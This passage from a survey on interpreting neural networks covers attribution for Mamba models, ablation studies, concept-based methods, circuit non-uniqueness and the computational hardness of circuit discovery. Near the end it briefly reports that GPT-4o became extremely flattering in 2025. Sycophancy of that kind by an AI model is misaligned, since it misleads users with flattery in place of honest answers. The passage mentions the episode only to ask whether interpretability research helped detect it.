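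A programmer marks the constants in the code and runs gradient × input on the modified network, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the sum of the scores was far from the network's output with plain gradient × input but close to it with MambaLRP. They attribute the remaining gap to biases.

### How well the corrected method works

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba language models on four text-classification tasks and used Vim-S, a vision model that reads an image as a sequence of patches. To test an explanation, they removed parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and tracked the score of the predicted class. The measure is the difference in area under the two curves, which is near zero for a random ranking; higher is better. The table gives results for film-review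 sentences and short medical biographies, both with a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, and for ImageNet photographs with Vim-S.

| Method | Reviews | Biographies | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy inputs | −0.68 | −1.91 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Hidden attention, multiplied across layers | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
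| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| LRP without the three fixes | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

Gradient × input did no better than chance on two of the tasks and much worse than chance on the biographies, where removing the words it ranked lowest did more damage than removing the words it ranked highest. The same method had done well on the convolutional text classifiers of Poerner and colleagues.

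Most of MambaLRP's improvement comes from the state-update fix, which ignores how a token changes the coefficients of the recurrence. Removing this fix lowered the score from 1.98 to 0.58 for the smallest language model on film reviews, and from 4.72 to 0.14 for Vim-S. For the same language model, the score fell to 1.72 without the output-gate fix and to 1.94 without the SiLU fix.

The method also found long-range dependence. In one generated summary, the model had to supply the year of an album's release, and the method assigned the relevance to earlier dates in the text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest using such scores to check retrieval tests, since a model can answer correctly while relying on the wrong passage, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

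### Why might an equal split work here?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried signal-take-all at the output gate, which gives all the relevance to the signal. This lowered the score from 1.98 to 1.58 on the reviews and from 4.72 to 3.59 on the photographs. Both results are worse than leaving the gate uncorrected, even though signal-take-all conserves relevance and the uncorrected gate doubles it.

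This partly reverses the LSTM results, because MambaLRP splits relevance equally only at the output gate. It gives no relevance to the multipliers inside Mamba's recurrence, which are the counterparts of an LSTM's input and forget gates. Both sets of experiments support giving no relevance to gates that control a memory.

The output gate still needs an explanation. No experiment has isolated the cause, so what follows is conjecture.

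One likely factor is how often the rule applies. In the LSTM experiments, the rule split relevance equally at the forget gate at every time step, so the share passed along the memory halved each time, leaving less than a thousandth on that path after ten steps. Mamba's output gate is outside the recurrence and acts once per layer, however long the text is.

The gate's activation function may matter too. A sigmoid gate stays between 0 and 1, so treating it as a valve is plausible. A SiLU gate can grow as large as the signal, and multiplying them is then more like multiplying two signals. The Taylor argument for signal-take-all also fails for a SiLU gate because, unlike a sigmoid gate, it can reach zero.

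A simpler possibility is that the equal split works because it keeps the gradient's direction and corrects its size, which is close to the reason Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give. At a single product, the equal split and gradient × input divide the credit in the same ratio, but gradient × input assigns twice as much in total. Because a skip connection carries a copy of the input around each Mamba block, doubling the relevance inside the block changes the balance between the block and the copy, and halving it restores that balance. Training the same Mamba model with a sigmoid output gate and comparing the two rules again would help to separate these explanations.

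### Reading Mamba as attention

The main rival to MambaLRP comes from *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024), which rewrites the state update so that tools made for transformers apply to it. Unrolling the recurrence with its changing coefficients gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = C_t\,\bar A_t \bar A_{t-1} \cdots \bar A_{s+1}\,\bar B_s$$

The number $\alpha_{t,s}$ acts as an attention weight because it measures how strongly token s contributes to the output at position t. Mamba doesn't compute these weights explicitly, which is why they are called "hidden" attention. One explanation method multiplies the weights of successive layers together, and another also uses the gradient of the class score.

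The rewriting is exact for one state-space layer, where it agrees with MambaLRP. MambaLRP treats the coefficients as constants, so token s contributes $\alpha_{t,s} x_s$, the same term as in the rewriting. The methods differ in the rest of the network, because the attention-based maps leave out negative evidence and MambaLRP also follows relevance through the output gates and the other layers. These differences probably explain much of MambaLRP's lead, though Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own version of the attention methods for language models.

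Like signal-take-all, hidden attention doesn't show which token made the model erase its state. The erasure appears only as low weights for the earlier tokens. A Mamba model that solved the Moneybag task by changing its step size would therefore get the same misleading explanation as the LSTM did.

*LaTIM* (2025) breaks down Mamba's computation into interactions between pairs of tokens. The SiLU activation prevents an exact breakdown, so the method uses an approximation. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) describes LaTIM's maps as more informative than those of MambaLRP or hidden attention on translation and retrieval.

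Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, borrowed *controllability* from engineering, where it means an input's ability to steer a system's state. They first measured how much each image patch could change the final state, using the product $\bar A_{L-1} \cdots \bar A_{k+1} \bar B_k$ for patch k of L. The highest scores were concentrated in the corners of the image, where the model's scans start and end. This happens because a patch's influence decays as the scan proceeds, as in recurrent networks, so the early patches have almost no influence on the final state.

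This was an artefact of the measurement. The classifier's input is the average of the outputs at all positions, not the final state, so Mabrok and Zafari instead measured each patch's influence on that average. They regard controllability as faithful by construction. But this influence has a size and no sign, and it is measured on the classifier's input rather than on a class score. A patch can therefore change the average a great deal and still lower the predicted class's score.

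### Giving the selection its share

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, try to credit the coefficients as well as the content. Their method explains the difference between the class score for an image and the score for a *reference*, such as an image of random noise. When a product ab changes from its reference value $a^0 b^0$, each factor receives the part of the change that it caused alone, plus half of the part that they caused together:

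$$R_a = b^0\,\delta a + \tfrac12\,\delta a\,\delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\,\delta b + \tfrac12\,\delta a\,\delta b$$

where δa and δb are the changes in the two factors. If both reference values are zero, this is the equal-halves rule. But suppose the signal is 2 in both cases and the gate rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The product changes by 1.4, and the gate receives all of it. So the division depends on which factor changed, and no fixed assumption about gates is necessary.

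The drawback is that the maps depend on the reference. Kakati and Puhan compared the maps for a uniform image of average colour with those for a black image, and the rank correlation between them was only 0.11, even though both sets of maps added up correctly.

They tested the method on two sizes of VMamba, a vision model that scans each image in four directions. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller model, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger one. With blurred replacements, the two methods scored about the same. On the smaller model, MambaLIFT took 8.7 seconds per image when it processed its four references one at a time, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP. These VMamba models have no output gate, so the comparison cannot help explain why the equal split works.

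The experiments are more informative about conservation. The sum of MambaLRP's scores on the smaller VMamba differed from the class score by a median of 31%, largely because the network has biases and other added constants that absorb relevance. MambaLRP still did nearly as well as a method that conserves its total almost perfectly. Kakati and Puhan also varied how they divided the three-factor product in the state update. Crediting the factors one after another, with each shared effect going to the last factor to change, conserved the total exactly, but the resulting maps had rank correlations of only 0.83 and 0.85 with the original ones. Checking conservation also failed to reveal an error they deliberately introduced in the slope of the SiLU.

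Kakati and Puhan then compared relevance with the effects of interventions. With noise references, the state's memory of earlier positions received 30% of the relevance in the smaller model, so stopping the model from carrying differences forward should have lowered the class score. Instead, the score rose by 29% of the difference under study. Across individual blocks, the rank correlation between a mechanism's relevance and the effect of resetting it was 0.29 for content, −0.09 for selection and −0.11 for memory. Such interventions may put the network into an unusual state, but the mismatch is too large to interpret these shares as causal effects, and Kakati and Puhan do not interpret them that way.

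### Which transformer tools transfer?

Attribution has to pass through each block, so it has to deal with every gate. Some other tools work on the activations between blocks, which exist in a stack of Mamba blocks just as they do in a transformer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested two such tools on recurrent models. The *tuned lens* is trained to extract a provisional next-token prediction from each layer. *Contrastive activation addition* takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and adds it to later activations to steer the output.

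Barez and colleagues report that researchers have had varying success adapting steering, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and the analysis of *circuits* (groups of components that together carry out a task) to Mamba or RWKV, a recurrent model based on a simplified form of attention. They add that work on transformers leaves open some questions about recurrent models, including how they store information in their state and how to trace a cause through many updates. A tool that reads or edits activations between blocks can work well without answering either question.

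Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) combined hidden attention with steering in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They used the hidden attention weights to summarise each layer's states and looked for parts of the summary that varied strongly with the step size. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba, they traced a bottleneck to layer 20 and multiplied the selected activations by 5 or 2. The procedure improved the results of seven state-space models on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27%, with no tuning on those benchmarks.

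That result is useful, but it only loosely supports the idea of a narrow bottleneck. In the 130-million-parameter model, the procedure selected 668 of 768 candidates, or 87%. Amplifying so much of a layer could help for reasons largely unrelated to which parts the researchers chose.

There are fewer tests on hybrids. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to work for other models with similar gates, but the Mamba models they tested have no attention layers. Jiang and Zhang exclude hybrids from their study. Ablation is also harder to interpret in a hybrid, because a fact can reach the output through the state or through attention. If each route can compensate for losing the other, removing either may change the output little even though the model normally uses both.

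### When many channels share one gate

Jiang and Zhang studied a pattern in Mamba models that they call the *state sink*, in which the step size tends to be large at boundary tokens, such as the start of a text or a new line. Transformers similarly tend to direct attention to the first token.

In the original Mamba, every *channel* (one number in the layer's representation, with its own small state) has its own step size. Mamba-2 groups channels into *heads*, and all the channels in a head share a step size, so Jiang and Zhang measured channels in Mamba and heads in Mamba-2. They averaged each unit's step-size input, before the softplus, separately for each kind of token. A unit counted as a start-of-text specialist if its average exceeded a threshold for the start-of-text marker and for no other kind of boundary. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, about 5% of heads qualified.

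They then silenced the specialists and measured how much the model's loss rose compared with silencing a random set of the same size. Loss is measured in *nats*, and one extra nat means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average. On the first eight tokens of a text, silencing the specialist channels of the original Mamba raised the loss by 3.76 nats in the smallest model and 2.13 in the largest. Silencing the specialist heads of Mamba-2 raised it by 1.12 nats at 1.3 billion parameters and 1.84 at 2.7 billion.

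The specialist heads clearly matter, but that alone doesn't show that they are the circuit for text boundaries. Jiang and Zhang also tested a second set, made up of the heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads, but silencing the second set did at least as much damage. The next table gives the extra loss in nats, again relative to random sets, for both full sets and for each set without the shared heads.

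| Model and tokens scored | Specialists | High-activation set | Specialists without shared heads | High-activation set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, new lines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, new lines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

The overlap explains more than the headline comparison suggests, but not everything, because in every row at least one set still has an effect after the shared heads are removed. In the smaller model, silencing the remaining specialists did less damage than silencing random heads. At the start of a text in the larger model, the effect of the high-activation set came from the 13 shared heads. Two separate groups of heads each have a clear effect only for new lines in the larger model, so that row is the best evidence that the location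 is not unique.

Similar activations were a poor guide to function. A larger group of heads, 27% of the total in one model and 35% in the other, responded to both the start of a text and new lines. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but random heads already reached 0.82 to 0.86. In the larger model, silencing the specialists raised the loss on new lines by 7.42 nats more than silencing random heads. The difference for the group that responded to both boundaries was −5.79 nats, meaning that silencing it did far less damage than silencing random heads.

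Next, Jiang and Zhang compared different interventions on the same specialist heads. Removing the part of the step size that depends on the input, or replacing the step size with its median, moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Suppressing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. An increase of 0.16 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 15%, while an increase of 7.3 nats divides it by more than a thousand. They had found these heads by reading their step sizes, but the variation in those step sizes accounts for little of what the heads do.

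This is nearly the test proposed above for an LSTM's gates. For these heads and tokens, the step size acts much like a fixed weight, so a method that treats it as a constant leaves out little. This does not hold for the original Mamba, where setting the specialist channels' step sizes to their median worsened predictions by 0.30 to 3.03 nats. The two architectures therefore need separate checks before anyone relies on MambaLRP's treatment of the recurrence.

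The heads also matter beyond the first few words. In a test that hides a fact in about 1,000 tokens of filler, the largest models of both architectures retrieved it in all 30 trials, but in none when the specialists were silenced. Silencing equally active heads that were not specialists did not reduce retrieval in Mamba-2. In the original Mamba, the corresponding test also reduced retrieval to zero, so several different sets of channels seem to be essential in that model.

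Jiang and Zhang suspect that the shared gate explains the difference between the architectures. Suppose one channel in a head needs to clear its state at the start of a text and another at each new line. Separate step sizes would let each channel respond to its own boundary, but a shared gate has to open for both, so its value doesn't show what each channel is doing. The step size then describes the head as a whole, while the content still differs from channel to channel. A single head may therefore be too large a unit for describing the content and too small for describing a function that several heads carry out together.

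Jiang and Zhang also grouped the original Mamba's channels at random into units of up to 64. About 29% of the units remained specialists, compared with 5% in Mamba-2, so coarser measurement alone does not explain the difference. The shared gate remains the best candidate, but the architectures also differ in head size, state size and training data. They predict the same mismatch in any network that gates more coarsely than it computes. They recommend choosing a second set of components by a different method and silencing the components that appear in only one set, which takes only two extra runs.

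Even the set of units that made up the sink depended on how it was measured. Jiang and Zhang had predicted that at least three of four other measures would largely agree with theirs about which units belong to it, but the overlap was between 7% and 15%, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

### Comparing the maps with human gaze

Stefani and colleagues compared explanations across architectures by how closely they match where people look. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer and a vision Mamba to classify birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions. Eye trackers had recorded 25 people without bird expertise looking at the same bird pictures, one radiologist looking at the X-rays, and 20 people looking freely at the faces. None of the networks was trained on the gaze data.

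On the X-rays, the Mamba model's maps had the highest overlap with the radiologist's gaze. They scored about 0.82 on a measure from 0 to 1 that compares how two maps spread their weight over the image. But their correlation with the gaze maps was −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the model finds the right region but that its scores within it are uninformative. The model may not have found the region, however, because a featureless map can also overlap well with a broad one. A completely flat map would score 0.69 if the gaze covered half of an image evenly.

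Another reason for caution is that a network can overlap more with a radiologist's gaze and still be less accurate. The Mamba model classified 64% of the X-rays correctly, the lowest of the three main networks. Freezing most of the transformer's weights during training raised its overlap with the gaze from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

Agreement with human gaze measures how plausible a map is to people, not how faithful it is to the model. For one ImageNet photograph, MambaLRP highlighted a watermark in Chinese characters that influenced the model's prediction. Few people would look there to identify the object, so a faithful map should disagree with their gaze. Once other tests have supported a map's faithfulness, such disagreement can help find images where the network may be relying on something a person would ignore.

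The study's results also don't support a ranking of the architectures, because each architecture had a different explanation method: Grad-CAM and two relatives for the convolutional network, a form of LRP for the transformer, and MambaLRP for the Mamba model. Only MambaLRP produces negative scores, and the comparison discarded them. Stefani and colleagues also describe MambaLRP as giving the output gate no relevance, the variant that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found less faithful. A difference between two maps could therefore come from the networks or the methods. Running one method, such as occlusion, on all three networks would help distinguish these causes.

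## Why is it hard to form a useful hypothesis about a network?

Jiang and Zhang could reject the idea that their specialist heads work by varying their step sizes because the idea was specific enough for a test to show it was false. Few descriptions of networks are that specific. Several obstacles arise before any testing starts, although some researchers think that good hypotheses come easily and only the testing is hard.

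### Claims that no result could contradict

Leavitt and Morcos think the main obstacle is that researchers make claims without a null hypothesis or an alternative outcome, so nobody knows what result would count against them. If a saliency map highlights a cat's ears, the null might be that the method highlights ears in any picture of a cat, whatever the network has learned. Many studies of saliency maps had no such baseline, and some of the methods failed when Adebayo and colleagues tested them by randomising the networks' weights.

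Pictures make this worse, because a striking image can make people feel they understand something whether or not the image is accurate. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. A common way to visualise a neuron is to adjust an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. For this neuron, the result may be a plain grey square.

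When an image has many pixels and each pixel value varies randomly around grey, plain grey is the single most probable image, but almost no noise images are close to it. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each has a standard deviation of 1, a typical noise image lies about √150,528 ≈ 388 units from grey, and nearly all noise images lie within 3 units of that distance, in a thin shell around grey. If a neuron's activation rises with the probability of the image, a search for the image that activates it most ends at plain grey. Someone who saw only that grey square might propose that the neuron detects blank surfaces, and would miss what normally activates it.

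Knowing what activates a neuron doesn't tell us whether the network needs it. Ablating the neuron only partly tests this, because the rest of the network learned its weights with that neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised networks during training for *class selectivity*, the degree to which a neuron's response differs between classes. A "cat neuron", for example, responds much more to cats than to other classes. This selectivity proved largely unnecessary, and some networks performed better with less of it.

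Leavitt and Morcos also cite two experiments in which people tried to predict a network's answers. Saliency maps didn't help in one and helped only slightly in the other. A useful hypothesis has to predict behaviour in new cases, so this is fairly direct evidence that the maps didn't help people form one.

Critics within the field argue that interpretability research treats hypotheses as conclusions. For example, researchers might see a picture suggesting that a neuron detects dogs, find that a few photographs of dogs activate it, and publish without testing the hypothesis further. Judging explanations by how convincing they seem also favours methods that work on simple mechanisms, and it encourages researchers to publish their best-looking examples.

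Leavitt and Morcos propose that researchers still start from intuition but turn it into a more precise claim, as in their rewritten hypothesis about selective neurons. Researchers should then choose a baseline and measure the result instead of inspecting pictures. If an explanation is meant to help people, they should test it on people. They should also be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. One study that Leavitt and Morcos praise found units in an image generator that control whether windows or people appear, which is a much stronger finding than a correlation between the units' activity and windows.

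All of this improves a hypothesis that someone already has. It gives less help with finding the first idea.

### Ideas limited to what people can name

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures whether a concept chosen by the user affects a network's output. To test whether "striped" matters for "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of a concept were enough in some experiments. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the direction v perpendicular to its boundary stands for the concept. If f(x) is the layer's activation for picture x and h is the zebra score computed from it, the sensitivity to the concept is

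$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Suppose there are two neurons, the gradient is (2, −1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Then S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

Even a random set of pictures produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This makes a null result possible, which saliency maps often did not allow.

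The user still has to supply the concepts that TCAV tests. In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results are sensible, but if a classifier's zebra score also depends on a texture that has no name, TCAV gives that texture no score, and the results don't show that anything is missing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretation cannot cover every human concept.

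A concept's name can also misdescribe what the network responds to. "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes, possibly because the example photographs of CEOs contained suits and ties. A high score for "CEO" might therefore mean only that the network responds to formal clothes.

*Network Dissection* (2017) automates the matching but still needs a list. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled the regions that show various concepts. For each unit k, it marks the 0.5% of image locations where the unit is most active. It then compares this region $M_k$ with the region $L_c$ labelled with concept c, across the whole dataset:

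$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeds a threshold. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the threshold is only 0.04, which two regions of equal size reach if they share about 8% of their area. The criticism is a little harsh, since a unit that marks 0.5% of all locations can score at most 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of them. Even with this low threshold, only a small fraction of the units in a ResNet matched any concept, and a match doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept.

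The unmatched units are the larger problem for someone looking for a hypothesis. *Network Dissection* warns that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. A low score could therefore mean either that the unit has no simple description or that Broden doesn't include the right one.

One response is to extend our vocabulary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines have different concepts and propose inventing words for both kinds. They taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. These experiments show that a new word can control a model, but they are weaker evidence that people can learn a concept only the machine has, because people already had the concepts of length and variety.

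Another reply is to let a method find the categories itself. The report on the monkey's choices by Ji-An and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because their idea came from plotting a two-unit network and contradicted what they had expected. Larger networks need more complex methods, which bring assumptions. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, needs no list of concepts. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that it still assumes features are rarely active and correspond to directions in activation space. Some versions also assume that a feature is never both weakly active and important. If the network breaks these assumptions, the features may look tidy but divide the computation incorrectly.

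### Several explanations that fit equally well

Suppose someone does find an explanation that reproduces a network's behaviour. Others may reproduce it just as well. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and six components that compute

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

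where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output combines all six components with ⊕. Duplicates cancel, and the output is always $x_2$.

A circuit here is a subset of the components. Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 compute $x_2$ correctly for every input. Researchers usually prefer small circuits, but "minimal" has several meanings, which Hadad and colleagues rank from weakest to strongest.

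| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | $v_1$ to $v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The locally minimal example contains two unnecessary components, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which works on its own. Five of the 16 circuits are subset-minimal: $v_1$, and the four pairs that combine one copy of $x_1$ with one copy of $x_1 \oplus x_2$. One explanation, based on $v_1$, is that the network copies its second input. Another, based on the pairs, is that it computes whether the inputs differ and then corrects for the first input.

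Choosing the smallest circuit is a convention, and it can mislead, because a circuit that can produce the behaviour alone need not contain everything the intact network depends on. The smallest circuit here leaves out $v_2$, yet removing $v_2$ from the full network changes the output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$.

The same thing happens in networks trained in the ordinary way. In those small enough to search exhaustively, researchers have found several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, and several interpretations of what a single circuit computes. They also tried a stricter test, copying some of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as a proposed algorithm predicted. Different algorithms passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the same network. Nobody can enumerate the explanations of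 larger networks, so we don't know whether they have more or fewer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They distinguish an explanation that only gives the right outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's, and they hold that the network's own computation is a definite target for explanation. Requiring the steps to match rules out many explanations, but it may not leave only one, since the small networks show that more than one algorithm can pass even a test of internal steps.

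Researchers can also give up on finding a unique explanation. Two explanations that make the same correct predictions are equally useful to someone who wants to predict or control a network. The practical difficulty is finding an input or an ablation for which their predictions differ. Jiang and Zhang found one by silencing only the heads that appeared in one of their two sets. A researcher who has thought of only one explanation has no reason to look for such a case.

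### A search that may take too long

Since every weight and activation is available, a computer might search for the right circuit. A network with 100 neurons has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible circuits, but search algorithms can often avoid checking every possibility. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether this is possible when searching for circuits. In their basic problem, an algorithm is given a feed-forward ReLU network, one input and a number u, and must decide whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output as the whole network on that input.

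They proved that this problem is *NP-hard*. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

The proof translates a puzzle about graphs into a network. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a *clique* is a group of points that are all joined to one another. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of k points is a well-known NP-hard problem. For a graph with V points and E lines, Adolfi and colleagues construct a network of V + E + 2 neurons. This network has a sufficient circuit of

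$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of k points. For a clique of three points the number is 8. A fast way of finding small circuits would therefore also be a fast way of finding cliques.

Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't help in general. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, if the standard conjectures hold, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and fast algorithms can't meet every percentage margin a user might choose. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the results to other searches, such as finding a small group of neurons whose ablation changes the output. Restricting the search to shallow networks did not make it tractable. Finding a small circuit that works for every input is probably harder still.

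Some more modest searches are fast. One finds every neuron that responds above a threshold to one set of inputs and below it to another, which may partly explain why lists of selective neurons are so common. Another finds a quasi-minimal circuit for one input. The algorithm fixes an order in which to remove neurons. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so somewhere in the order there is a neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour. A binary search finds such a neuron in about 20 tests, even among a million neurons. The result is a working circuit with one neuron known to matter, though many of the others may be superfluous.

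Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding programs, which remove one component at a time as long as the network's behaviour is preserved, are solving this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits these programs find often contain unnecessary parts and fail on inputs outside the test set.

However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast algorithm that works on every network, including one whose weights encode a graph puzzle. Gradient descent may produce networks whose circuits are easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues show that the single-input circuit problem can be translated into *satisfiability*, the problem of making a logical formula true. Satisfiability is also NP-hard, but existing programs solve it reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues still doubt that trained networks are easy cases, because existing circuit-finding methods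 often return conflicting and unfaithful circuits. That evidence is only suggestive, since poor methods could fail on easy problems too.

The proofs also leave room for a good guess. Finding the smallest circuit for one input may take impossibly long, but checking a proposed circuit on that input takes a single run. Checking every possible input is much harder, and testing a sample can miss failures between the sampled points. Hadad and colleagues borrowed tools from *neural network verification*, which prove that a property holds throughout a region of inputs. Their programs accept a circuit C only if

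$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of a chosen image}$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit's output and $f_G$ the full network's. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the network so that both receive the same input, and have the verifier bound the difference between the outputs. On vision models that are standard in verification research, their circuits came with this guarantee, while tiny changes to the image could break circuits chosen by sampling.

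The guarantee covers only small regions around the chosen images. For the algorithm that tries removing each component until no single removal succeeds, the number of checks may grow with the square of the network's size, and each check can be slow. The guarantee also shows only that the selected components reproduce the behaviour. A researcher still has to propose what those components compute, because searching over subsets doesn't reveal it.

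### Behaviour with no short explanation

The broadest doubt is that a network may have no explanation short enough for a person to propose. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues this against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its neurons and circuits. It compares networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph captured what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do it. A shorter description would also leave out unusual cases, where simple rules fail and safety problems often arise.

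*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) uses games to illustrate the difficulty. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out many others that would still improve play. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that deal with the world to resemble Go, because much knowledge consists of particular facts that don't follow from anything simpler, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable constants, which is still far too many to read.

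They recommend studying the architecture, the training objective and the learning rule, which fit in a few pages of code. AI Frontiers recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons. Both approaches still require a hypothesis, but a short one may be possible at these levels.

A useful hypothesis only has to predict one kind of behaviour, so the compression argument is weaker against it than against a complete account of a large network. On Yelp reviews, a classifier that ignores word order did almost as well as the gated networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied. The hypothesis that these networks count positive and negative words therefore accounts for most of their success at classifying sentiment. It explains little about the reviews that only the gated networks classify correctly, so the worry about unusual cases still applies to those.

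Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He also disputes AI Frontiers' claim that the field has a poor track record. The deconvolution work of 2013 helped its developers build a better ImageNet classifier, and the discovery of a copying mechanism in transformers led to better state-space models.

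Experiments are easier on neural networks than in biology, because a researcher can record or change any activation exactly. But this doesn't make the right explanation easy to find, as Adolfi and colleagues' computational hardness results show for circuits. People also design only the architecture and the training procedure, not the algorithm that training produces.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat interpretability as a natural science of artificial objects, in which researchers observe, conjecture and try to refute. On this view, it is normal for a young science to lack an obvious hypothesis. They also argue that explanations should exist, because a network that performs well on new inputs must have captured some regularity in its training data, and a shorter description can express that regularity.

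People may not be able to follow that description. A compressed computer file, for example, is shorter than the original but usually harder to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. Success on small networks supports the conjecture only weakly, because researchers chose many of those networks for their simplicity.

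Potts concedes that there is little evidence that interpretability research has improved safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem by reading its answers, and developers fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of its circuits or activations contributed.

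## When is exploratory analysis needed, and how are its findings checked?

Some failures are harder to see than GPT-4o's flattery because they improve a model's test results. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised some horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The tag also appeared in the test photographs, so the classifier's accuracy looked excellent.

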